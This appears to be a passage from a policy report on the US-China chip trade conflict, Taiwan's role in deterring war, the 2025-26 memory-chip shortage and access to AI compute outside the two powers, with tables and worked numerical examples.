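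Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in an interview that Xi would attend, the Russian news site Vesti reported on 5 December.

### A pause, or a limit on both sides?

The main rounds look like this:

| American move | Chinese answer | Size of the answer | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | Smaller | Both in force, with American changes since |
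| Memory controls and 140 blacklistings, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Small in value, but a near-total refusal | American controls in force; most of the Chinese ban suspended |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets | Reached every country | Tariffs struck down in court, new ones planned; licences in force |
| Rule on subsidiaries, September 2025 | Control of foreign goods with Chinese rare earths, October 2025 | Larger | Both suspended |
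| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | No new restriction yet | American rule in force |

In each of these rounds the United States moved first. In Macao News, Joe Mazur, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, described Beijing's policy as "never striking first but always striking back". That fits the table up to 2025, but China does not treat every country this way. According to CSIS, it restricted rare earths to Japan in 2026 to discourage Japanese support for Taiwan, and was not responding to a Japanese trade restriction.

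The table supports the view that the truce is only a pause, because hardly any measure has been withdrawn for good. China ended its block on Nexperia's chips, but its other countermeasures are still in force or will return if their suspension expires. Its controls have spread from two minor metals to rare earths, magnets and robots, and it recently banned exports of tunnel-boring machines too, according to ETV Bharat's *China Imposes Export Controls On Legged Robots, Related Technologies* (2026). American controls have spread from chips to memory and rented compute. The truce has also become more fragile, since its first term was a year and its extension only two months.

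China's responses grew steadily harsher until October 2025, then stopped escalating. Neither government has brought back the two measures it suspended in Busan, which would probably do the most damage. CSIS argues that China's rare-earth controls have repeatedly restrained Washington's use of its own economic weapons. Trump put off tougher chip limits before Shenzhen, according to CNA, and told reporters that he did not want to "insult China just before you get there".

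In late November, Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban despite a new grievance. It could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out. But so little gallium had reached the United States during the suspension that China may have given up almost nothing by extending it, which makes the extension weaker evidence of restraint. Beijing's decision two weeks earlier to keep the October 2025 rare-earth regime on hold mattered more to manufacturers, but it came before the chip rule, so it doesn't show how Beijing responds to new pressure.

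Beijing may also have reasons for restraint besides mutual dependence. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, where he is likely to seek a fourth term. Beijing may also be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule, especially since Trump's officials disagree about chips. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told reporters that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and still had "many options". A few weeks is too short a time to tell whether Beijing is afraid to retaliate or is waiting for a better time to do it.

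So far, the chokepoints seem to limit how much harm each side does to the other without stopping either from adding restrictions. The cycle of increasingly severe retaliation ended in October 2025, so the restrictions are not spiraling automatically for now. But the arrangement is not yet stable, because the United States added a major restriction between two renewals and China has not yet decided how to respond.

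### What 2027 would look like under each view

If the truce is a pause, its most serious terms should fail soon after one side takes a step the other considers too large. The suspensions expire on 10 and 27 January. China could then revive its control over foreign-made magnets, and the United States could revive its rule on subsidiaries and raise the planned tariff to 40%. One or both would also restrict something new. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, expects more tit-for-tat once the new Congress meets in January, and thinks China would fall back on rare earths.

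If mutual chokepoints deter both governments from escalating, we would expect the two to keep renewing the truce, perhaps for only a few months at a time. Magnet shipments would stay near 500 tonnes a month or rise, and the suspended measures would stay suspended even after a serious dispute. More controls on robots, software or telecommunications would be weak evidence for either view, since both are consistent with them.

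The MATCH Act, the American bill on chipmaking machines that the Dutch oppose, could be the clearest test. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told CNA that it was likely to be "a pretty big red line for China". Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections, have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls, according to NDTV. If the bill became law and China still kept its October 2025 regime suspended, that would be much better evidence of restraint than the calm of November 2026. If China revived the regime and Washington then negotiated to have it withdrawn within weeks, as in 2025, the chokepoints would have ended the escalation but not prevented it.

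The balance could also change during the year. The Prospect Foundation, a think tank in Taiwan, argues that China's leverage has peaked and is already declining as other countries build their own processing plants. That would give Beijing a reason to use it early. But the decline looks slow. Hart and Funaiole do not expect new gallium projects to reach full capacity before mid-2027. The United States produced only about a third of the rare-earth compounds and metals it used in 2025, and China supplied 71% of its imports, or nearly half of American consumption. The Trump administration has committed over $7.3 billion to closing the gap, but CSIS doubts that the largest projects will meet commercial demand, especially for heavy rare earths, even by the end of the decade. American manufacturers will therefore remain vulnerable throughout 2027, and China will still need foreign chips and chipmaking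 machines.

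## Does dependence on Taiwan deter war?

An attack on Taiwan would be the gravest possible escalation in the contest over chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips there. Many Taiwanese believe that this concentration of chipmaking also protects them, an idea known as the "silicon shield".

### The shield

The argument for deterrence is that China will not attack Taiwan because Chinese factories need Taiwanese chips, and that other countries will defend the island because their factories need them too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that losing Taiwan's output would be "an economic apocalypse", according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

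China could not escape the problem by capturing the plants. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, note that TSMC depends on ASML's machines, which contain German lasers and optics, and on mostly American design software and Japanese chemicals. Foreign suppliers could stop serving a captured plant, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Unlike a captured oil field, the plants might be useless to an invader. Pham and Scholten therefore think the whole supply network protects Taiwan. In their research, the volume of trade between two countries matters less for peace than whether the goods have substitutes.

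It is less certain that other countries would defend Taiwan. The United States avoids explicitly committing to do so, and Donald Trump suggested in his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defence as it would for insurance. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed Taiwan to move half of its chip production to the United States, and *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?* (Lomberg, 2025) describes American military protection as what Taiwan would lose by refusing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* urges Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan to argue for the island's stability, both at home and with Beijing.

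The United States might, however, defend Taiwan even if it no longer needed the island's chips. Templeman and Mastro argue in *Deepening US-Taiwan Cooperation through Semiconductors* that American interests in Taiwan are much older than its leading chip companies and will outlast them.

### Cutting China off

American export controls may weaken the shield, because a country that cannot buy Taiwan's best chips loses less if production stops. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, add that China might even gain from a halt. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to win a decisive lead in AI, they could attack Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply, much as a state might sabotage a rival's AI project. They would have most reason to attack before American plants could replace Taiwanese ones, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do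 not expect before 2030. Both still think that politics will matter most to Beijing, and that Chinese leaders may not expect human-level AI soon.

The November 2026 rule on remote access strengthens this argument. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that rented and smuggled chips together supply more than two-fifths of China's AI compute. Most of these chips are Nvidia chips that TSMC made. If Washington closed both routes, China's AI laboratories would have far less to lose from a war that stopped TSMC.

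But AI chips are only part of what China gets from Taiwan. TSMC also makes most of the chips that the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo and Honor buy from the design firms Qualcomm and MediaTek, according to Bloomberg Economics. The controls on AI chips don't restrict that trade, so they have reduced the harm a war would do to China's AI laboratories much more than the harm it would do to its economy.

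China's possible gain is limited too. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and most of them are in the United States. Stopping TSMC would keep the American lead in compute from growing much further but would not erase it. A Chinese leader who feared falling permanently behind might still think that gain worthwhile.

Pham and Scholten worry more about a slower effect. If the controls lead China to replace its foreign suppliers, it will have less to fear from losing access to them. They want narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They concede that someone who thinks war is most likely in the next few years could reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead. Their case depends on the danger lasting well beyond those years.

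### Moving the factories

TSMC's new plants in Arizona raise a similar problem on the American side. Pham and Scholten argue that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make enough chips at home. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues instead that the plants tie Taiwan's chip industry into the US economy and so give Washington more reason to prevent a disruption. This is plausible as long as the plants cannot run without Taiwan, but becomes less so as they become more independent.

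Taiwan tries to control how quickly that happens. Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, says Taiwan has long insisted that the newest manufacturing technology stay on the island at first. Taiwanese officials call the limit "N-2", meaning a plant abroad should be at least two generations behind the newest process at home.

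Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology. TSMC's first Arizona plant began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025. The second is built, and TSMC is installing equipment for 3-nanometre production, which should start in the third quarter of 2027, according to its October 2026 earnings call. In Taiwan, TSMC is already increasing 2-nanometre production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and plans to begin volume production of the next generation, A14, in 2028, according to the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews (2026).

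Arizona's second plant will therefore start one generation behind Taiwan's mass production and fall two behind in 2028. Before then, it will meet the N-2 rule only if officials count processes still in trial production.

TSMC pledged another $100 billion for Arizona in July 2026, which brought its total American commitment to $265 billion. The site could eventually have ten chip plants and two packaging plants, but TSMC has given no construction timetable, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. The company told investors in October that it would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. That would put about 70% of the new plants in Taiwan, though this is only a rough guide to capacity because plants differ in size.

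The Straits Times reported in April 2026 that even the chips TSMC makes in America go to Taiwan for packaging. A blockade would therefore also interrupt the supply of finished AI chips from Arizona. American packaging plants would fix this but would not make the industry self-sufficient. American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Industry executives estimate that American-made chips also cost over 25% more, and the higher price discourages customers from switching.

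For now, then, the United States still depends on Taiwan, and the fear that it will lose interest is mostly about the 2030s.

### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce world output by about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, in its first year.

| Scenario | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
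| War between the United States and China | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% |
| Full blockade of Taiwan | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | −0.6% | −0.2% | −0.2% |

The model combines shocks to chip supply, trade and financial markets. For chips, Bloomberg starts with the share of world capacity that would be lost without Taiwan, which is 62% for the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and 31% for less advanced ones. It assumes that industries using chips would cut production in roughly the same proportion, so a carmaker short of 30% of its chips would make about 30% fewer cars, even if the missing chips are cheap. Bloomberg then uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how much business the carmaker's steel supplier would lose.

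In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, and trade between the United States and China falls to zero. Production of advanced electronics outside China drops by 75%. Chinese manufacturers keep the chips that China no longer exports, so their shortfall is only 30%.

Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high and others make it too low. Stockpiles would reduce the losses, and a war might last only a few months, while Bloomberg's estimate covers a full year. But the model leaves out a Chinese ban on magnets and critical minerals, and its financial shock may be too small for stock markets that rely heavily on AI. It also assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. If every industry that depends on chips shut down completely, the world would lose more than 15% of its output.

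A confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry, described by Newsmax, estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11% and China's by 16%. The American figure is more than three times Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade. The size of the losses is very uncertain, but in both studies China loses more than the United States.

Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in October 2026. It used input-output tables to trace chips through each economy, modelled the loss of Taiwan and a separation of supply chains, and found China 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. This is close to the result of Bloomberg's blockade scenario, in which China's loss is 2.8 times America's. The agreement is limited support for the conclusion because both studies rely on such tables, which cannot show how well industries would improvise in a crisis.

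Bloomberg's figures also suggest that the economic penalty would do more to deter China from starting a crisis than from escalating one, because most of China's loss would come with a blockade. Going from a blockade to war would cost China another 2.1% of its output and the United States another 3.4%, so the United States would have more to lose economically from escalation. This comparison is rough because it assumes a year-long blockade, which Bloomberg considers unlikely.

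### RAND's exercise

Economic models leave out what governments would do under pressure. In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) studied this for RAND with a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions as an imagined crisis unfolds. The players came from the executive and legislative branches of the US government and from industries that rely on chips. They worked through two scenarios in which China tried to unify with Taiwan, one peaceful and one contested.

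The players found no good short-term response to losing Taiwan's chips, and the United States gained no advantage in either scenario. Supporting Taiwanese resistance risked economic turbulence too long and severe to sustain politically. Most players had not known how closely the parts of the chip supply chain depend on each other, or how long it would take to build an alternative.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that China is more exposed. Martin and colleagues argue that the advantage belongs to whichever side can best withstand the disruption, and by Epoch AI's measure that is the United States. But endurance also depends on politics, and an American president facing an election might tolerate smaller losses than Xi Jinping would. In a peaceful unification, the plants could also keep running under Chinese control, so the United States could lose access to chips that China still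 received.

The exercise is better evidence about American preparation than about Chinese intentions. None of the players had to make the decision as a Chinese leader, and a different group might have chosen differently. The exercise also took place before TSMC began production in Arizona, so the United States would start from a slightly better position now.

Martin and colleagues recommend moving some chip production out of Taiwan, because a country that could survive losing Taiwan's chips would make more credible threats. Pham and Scholten fear that such a country would care less about preventing that loss. Dependence probably gives Washington a stronger reason to prevent an attack than to fight one that has already begun, since the plants would have stopped by then. That is a reason to build some capacity in the United States, though copying Taiwan's whole industry there would weaken the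 motive to prevent an attack. Pham and Scholten accept a TSMC plant in Arizona and object mainly to rebuilding the entire supply chain in the United States.

### Would leaders be deterred?

A government considering war compares the expected loss with what it hopes to gain. The economic studies estimate the loss but not how much Xi values unification, which he has tied to the Communist Party's legitimacy. One leader might accept an 11% loss that another would find unthinkable.

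Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a warning that economic damage may not deter war, because Vladimir Putin went ahead despite the likely harm to Russia's economy. Pham and Scholten consider it a poor comparison, since Russia could sell its oil and gas to other buyers, while China has nowhere else to get the most advanced chips. That difference matters, but it shows only that war would do more economic damage to China, not how much damage would be enough to deter it.

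It is also hard to tell why the peace has lasted. American intelligence agencies reported in 2026 that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027", according to The Straits Times. The silicon shield could explain the lack of a plan, but so could fear of military failure, which in Bloomberg's view would be catastrophic for the party. The status quo dates from 1979, before Taiwan made the world's best chips, so something else must have kept the peace at first.

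China also has options that would leave the plants running. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution told Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026) that "China's Plan A is to take Taiwan without a fight". Military drills, ship inspections and restricted zones could scare off insurers and shipping companies without a declared blockade. Bloomberg considers higher tension of this general kind the most likely of its scenarios, and it would reduce China's output by only 0.6%, so the silicon shield gives Taiwan little protection against it.

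Pham and Scholten think supply chains could deter such pressure as well, if governments made clear in advance which Chinese actions they would retaliate against and which reversals they would reward. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States would have to agree on what to cut off and when. They have had trouble agreeing even on which chipmaking machines ASML may sell to China in peacetime.

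## Would international rules have prevented the chip shortages?

The two largest chip shortages since 2020 began without a war over Taiwan, though such a war could cut off the supply of chips within days. Carmakers ran short of simple chips from 2020 to 2022, and makers of phones, PCs and cars have been short of memory since late 2025. Whether an agreement between governments could have prevented either shortage depends on its cause.

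### Where the memory went

The current shortage mainly affects DRAM, the working memory that phones and computers use to run programs, but also affects NAND flash, which stores files. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, and about 95% according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

The shortage followed a glut that gave manufacturers little reason to build new plants. In early 2023 there were 31 weeks' worth of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Stocks returned to normal by 2024, while orders for AI data centres kept growing. Manufacturers met those orders by moving production from consumer memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and other data-centre memory, which earns them more, according to the market research firm IDC (2025).

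One bit of HBM takes about as much manufacturing capacity as three bits of ordinary DRAM. Suppose the world's plants can make 100 units of ordinary DRAM and their owners move 20% of that capacity to HBM. Output of ordinary DRAM falls to 80 units. The converted capacity yields 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7 units of HBM, so total output falls by about 13%, to 86.7. At the same ratio, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Nvidia B300 take as much capacity as the memory for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

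Ordinary buyers can get less memory even when output grows. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, expects memory capacity to grow by about 19% a year, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will use 50% to 70% of the memory produced in 2026. If they use 60 of every 100 units one year and their demand then grows by 40%, they will take 84 of the 119 units produced the next year, leaving 35 for everyone else instead of 40.

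DRAM and HBM prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 (Yang and Chang, *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips*, 2026). In the second quarter, DRAM prices rose another 47% and NAND prices rose 63% (Mediasat, *IDC*, 2026). By the middle of the year, DRAM therefore cost almost three times as much as at the end of 2025.

Large AI buyers protected themselves with long contracts. In December 2026 IDC estimated that multiyear agreements and AI orders tied up about half of memory makers' available capacity. Some cloud companies have secured supplies through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026). These contracts shift the shortage onto other buyers. If buyers want 110 units and suppliers can make only 100, cutting every order by the same percentage leaves each buyer about 9% short. If contracts guarantee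 50 of those units to some buyers, the rest want 60 but get 50, and are about 17% short.

New supply will take years. A memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS, and Micron's two new plants in Idaho will not open before 2027. IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028, and thinks AI and server customers will get the new capacity first. Its forecasts for phones and PCs, published on 2 December 2026, are bleak:

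| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone shipments | 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| Average phone price | $586 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
| PC shipments | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |
| Average PC price | +34.8% in the fourth quarter, compared with a year earlier | +15.7% |

Part of the rise in average phone prices comes from cheap models disappearing. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Forecasters disagree about the total. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects phone shipments to fall by only 6% in 2027, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). The shortage is falling hardest on poorer regions, although no government decided that it should. The same article reports that IDC expects a 20.1% drop in the Middle East and Africa and a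 3% drop in the United States, where buyers choose more expensive phones and often pay in instalments.

### Car chips and double ordering

The car-chip shortage began with a forecasting mistake. When the pandemic hit in spring 2020, carmakers expected weak sales and cut their chip orders. Foundries gave the production slots to makers of laptops and other electronics, which people working from home were buying in large numbers. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the slots were taken. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese chip plant reduced supply further in early 2021. Car factories stopped assembly lines and sent workers home, and the disruption took years to resolve, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno's *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026).

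Buyers can make a chip shortage look much worse by ordering more than they need. Suppose buyers together need 110 chips a month and suppliers can make 100. The suppliers fill the same share of every order, so each buyer gets 91% of what it asked for. Next month the buyers inflate their orders to make up the difference, but because they all do it, each gets no more chips than before.

| Month | Chips buyers need | Chips ordered | Share of each order filled | Apparent shortfall |
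|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 91% | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 83% | 21 |
| 3 | 110 | 133 | 75% | 33 |
| 4 | 110 | 146 | 68% | 46 |

By the fourth month, the shortfall looks more than four times as large as it is. A buyer that still ordered only what it needed would get 68% of that amount, so buyers have a reason to order more than they need. A supplier that built enough capacity to make all 146 chips ordered would have a third more than its customers could use.

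Stockpiling has a different effect because the buyer actually takes the extra chips. If every buyer adds four weeks of stock over six months, monthly demand rises by about 15%, from 110 to 127. If they then use up that stock over another six months, demand falls to 93, which is less than suppliers can make. The shortage becomes a surplus even though factories are using as many chips as before.

Some companies certainly hoarded chips, but the typical chip user held very little stock. A US Commerce Department survey of chip makers and users, published in January 2022, found that the median stock held by users had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

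There is better evidence of stockpiling in 2026. PC and phone makers had already rushed out products in late 2025 to get ahead of price rises, according to IDC (2026). PC sellers kept building up stock in the first half of 2026, and third-quarter shipments then fell 20.1% from a year earlier, after falling only 3.8% in the second quarter (Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026)). Shipments for the two quarters combined were down about 12%. Early buying may therefore have moved about six million PCs from the third quarter to the second, but it doesn't explain the overall decline.

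*From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of memory chip hoarding from Shenzhen to California but doesn't estimate how much there was. Long contracts probably limit double ordering, since buyers have to pay for everything they order. These contracts also favour companies that can commit money years ahead.

### What industry asked Washington to do

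On 3 June 2026 nine American trade associations, representing carmakers, retailers, broadband companies, medical device manufacturers and other businesses, wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) suggested seven measures. Most were uncontroversial, such as faster plant construction, closer tracking of the market and quicker approval of redesigned products. But the associations also wanted the government to ensure that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market". While supply is fixed, this would mean diverting memory from data centres.

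On 1 July, SEMI warned the US administration that interventions that distorted prices or capacity decisions could worsen the shortage. It wanted the government to leave long-term contracts alone and extend tax breaks for American production (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). It also proposed tax credits for people buying phones and laptops.

SEMI has an interest in this dispute, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are all members and IDC expects memory makers' revenue to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. Its argument is still partly right, because a company that expects the government to cap its prices in every shortage has less reason to build a plant that will lose money in the next glut. But with revenue growing that quickly, reserving a small share of memory for carmakers or hospitals would probably not stop anyone from building. The proposed tax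 credits are harder to defend, since they would help people bid for phones without adding any memory, and some of the money would go to the memory makers.

A reservation would also leave AI companies with much less HBM. In the earlier example, moving a quarter of the converted capacity back would raise ordinary output from 80 units to 85, or about 6%, but would cut HBM output by 25%. An American government that wants the largest possible lead in AI is unlikely to accept that cut in exchange for slightly cheaper laptops.

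### Powers that governments already had

Governments can sometimes override private contracts. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose Title I lets the president require companies to accept certain government contracts and fill them before other orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. Memory for missiles or military computers might meet these conditions, but making laptops cheaper would not.

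President Trump used other parts of the act repeatedly in 2026. In June he invoked a section that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government, so that weapons manufacturers could work together on supply problems (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). In October he used its financial incentives for oil production and refining. He does not appear to have used the act to allocate memory. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would make such allocation harder by limiting Title I to declared emergencies and natural disasters.

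The Biden administration was also cautious during the car-chip shortage. It asked companies for data on their inventories and orders, and warned that it could compel them to answer, but it did not order foundries to supply carmakers.

The European Union's Chips Act, in force since September 2023, came too late for that shortage. If EU governments declare a chip crisis, the European Commission can require certain plants to prioritize orders for critical sectors such as health and energy. It can also buy chips on behalf of several countries. EU governments do not appear to have declared a crisis over memory chips. Doing so would achieve little, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make no DRAM in the EU, and a priority order can't move production there.

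The US government also has little direct control over memory chip production. Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS, and Samsung and SK Hynix make most of theirs in South Korea. The South Korean government therefore has the most direct control over the plants, but it has a strong reason to protect two of its largest exporters.

Governments can also put their own buyers first through trade rules, as BIS does with its conditions on H200 sales to China. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio sought similar priority for the American car industry, urging the Commerce Department to make sure that Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix fully supplied it. He warned that plants in Ohio could stop as early as May.

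A policy of meeting domestic demand first moves a shortage abroad. Suppose the world needs 100 units of memory and has 80, so a proportional split would give every country 80% of what it needs. If a country that needs 25 takes all 25, the others get 55 of the 75 they need, or 73%. If a second country of the same size does the same, the remaining countries get 60%. Each of them then has more reason to restrict exports of whatever it makes.

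### The Hormuz crisis

The memory shortage was well under way when the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. The war has limited global energy shipments and raised the price of crude oil and diesel, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Much of the oil and gas from the Persian Gulf normally leaves through the Strait of Hormuz. Chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea are exposed because both countries import nearly all their fuel. Chipmakers also use helium to cool wafers, and about a third of the world's supply normally comes from Qatar through the strait.

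IDC's forecasts give a rough idea of how much the war added to the shortage of consumer devices. Just before the attack, IDC expected companies to ship 1.12 billion phones in 2026. By December, its estimate had fallen only about 3%, to 1.09 billion. Over the same period, IDC raised its forecast for the increase in the average phone price from 14% to 28.7%, but it mainly blames memory for the slump. The war probably raised chipmakers' costs and weakened demand for phones, but there is little sign that it caused the shortage or greatly reduced the number of chips.

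Governments are much better prepared to share out oil than memory chips. Oil-importing countries keep emergency stocks that they can release within weeks, but a memory maker that needs more capacity has to build a plant.

### What a rule could have changed

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to either shortage, so the weights in this table are judgements based on the evidence above.

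| Cause | Car chips, 2020–22 | Memory, 2025–26 | What an international rule could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in demand, and slow construction | Main cause | Main cause, by a wide margin | Little, unless it had paid for stocks or spare plants years earlier |
| Double ordering and stockpiling | Probably made it much worse | Changed the timing of purchases more than the total | Share data on orders and stocks |
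| Export rules | Small part | Small part so far, perhaps larger from 2027 | Limit new restrictions |
| Accidents and war | Made it worse in 2021 | Raised costs | Little |

Export rules played some part in the car-chip shortage. Huawei stockpiled chips before American restrictions took full effect in September 2020, and some customers of the Chinese foundry SMIC looked for other suppliers after Washington blacklisted it that December. Both increased demand at foundries that were already busy, but carmakers would have lost their production slots anyway.

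The dispute over memory chips is about two Chinese companies, CXMT and YMTC, which are on a Pentagon list of firms with military links. Apple asked the Trump administration for permission to buy from them. Permission might not have helped much, because CXMT was already short of capacity (Yang, 2026, *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*). Any chips Apple bought would have left fewer for other customers.

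American controls on chipmaking machines matter more, because they can limit how many plants CXMT builds. All the smaller producers together make between 5% and 10% of the world's DRAM. If they had been twice as large, their extra output would have replaced between a quarter and a half of the ordinary memory lost in the 20% example. Removing the controls would have had this effect only if nothing else had kept these producers from doubling in size.

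Members of Congress from both parties, however, want tighter controls on both companies. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) argues that every purchase from them would help the Chinese military and that subsidised memory could ruin Western producers. An international rule that removed the controls would therefore have had to overcome objections unrelated to the shortage.

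A rule against export restrictions would be most useful if several governments started to reserve memory chips for their own industries. None of the main producing countries appears to have done so in 2026, so the rule would not yet have had anything to prevent. The WTO already bans export restrictions, but it allows temporary ones against critical shortages of essential products, which is when governments are most tempted to impose them.

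Better information would have helped more with double ordering. If suppliers had reported total orders and buyers had reported their stocks, everyone could have seen that an apparent shortfall of 46 chips was really only 10. But companies keep these figures secret, and a buyer could still gain by exaggerating.

An agreement could have made the most difference by paying for a stockpile of memory chips. A shortfall of 20% for a year equals about ten weeks' supply, and the industry had 31 weeks' worth in early 2023, when memory was cheap. Governments that bought part of that stock would have supported the manufacturers during the glut and had something to release in 2026. A stockpile would suit cars, which mostly use older types of memory, better than newer phones and computers, which often need newer types. One country could build a stockpile alone, but sharing the cost by agreement would be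 fairer because buyers elsewhere would also get lower prices. Governments would have had to agree in 2023, when hardly anyone was worried about running out.

### From shortage to glut

Another glut could follow this shortage. Memory price surges have typically lasted 12 to 18 months, according to Deloitte, though this one is likely to last longer because advanced plants take more time and money to build. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new plants in South Korea. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists overcapacity among the risks of the AI memory boom.

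A fall in AI demand could bring on the surplus quickly, because manufacturers can convert HBM capacity back to ordinary memory. In the earlier example, converting all 20% back would raise ordinary memory from 80 to 100 units, a 25% increase, without any new plants. Acer's chief executive expects new Chinese capacity to lower PC prices in the second half of 2027. But IDC does not expect prices to stabilise before late 2028 even if AI spending cools, partly because of the long contracts, according to Windows Central's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026).

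If governments agreed in 2026 to force manufacturers to build more chip plants, most of the new plants would open in 2028 or later, when they might no longer be needed. The governments would have to decide in advance who would pay for any that sat idle.

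## How do countries outside the United States and China get compute?

Most countries outside the United States and China rent computing power from foreign companies. Some also buy chips for a national programme, share them with neighbours or bargain with a supplier. Few governments buy enough chips to get the long contracts that protected the largest AI companies from the shortages of 2026. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* cites data on large computing clusters that would leave only 10%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, although Europe produces about a quarter of the world's economic output.

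### Where the chips are and who runs them

Public cloud companies rent computing power to anyone who pays. They group their data centres into regions, and customers choose which region to use. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins recorded which Nvidia chips six of these companies offered in each region in October 2023. Countries with the A100 or H100, which suit the training of new models, formed the "Compute North". Countries with only the older V100, which is more useful for running finished models, formed the "Compute South". This group included Taiwan, although it manufactures the chips. All other countries formed the "Compute Desert".

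Oxford researchers carried out a larger census in 2025, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips fit for training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with chips fit only for running models | 13 | 9 |

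Some of the increase may come from adding three European companies. In South America, Argentina, Chile and Peru had V100s in 2023, but by 2025 only Brazil had any AI chips. Either the cloud companies withdrew the old chips or the researchers stopped counting them.

A start-up in the Compute Desert can still rent chips abroad. For example, a Kenyan company can use a data centre in Ireland with a slightly longer delay, but Kenya's government has no authority over the machines there.

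According to OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, the method covers companies that account for over 70% of the world's public cloud spending, but it records only which types of chip a region has, not how many. A region with a few dozen A100s therefore counts as much as one with thousands. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that American regions probably had more chips of each type, so the real gap is likely to be wider than the table shows. The census also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers.

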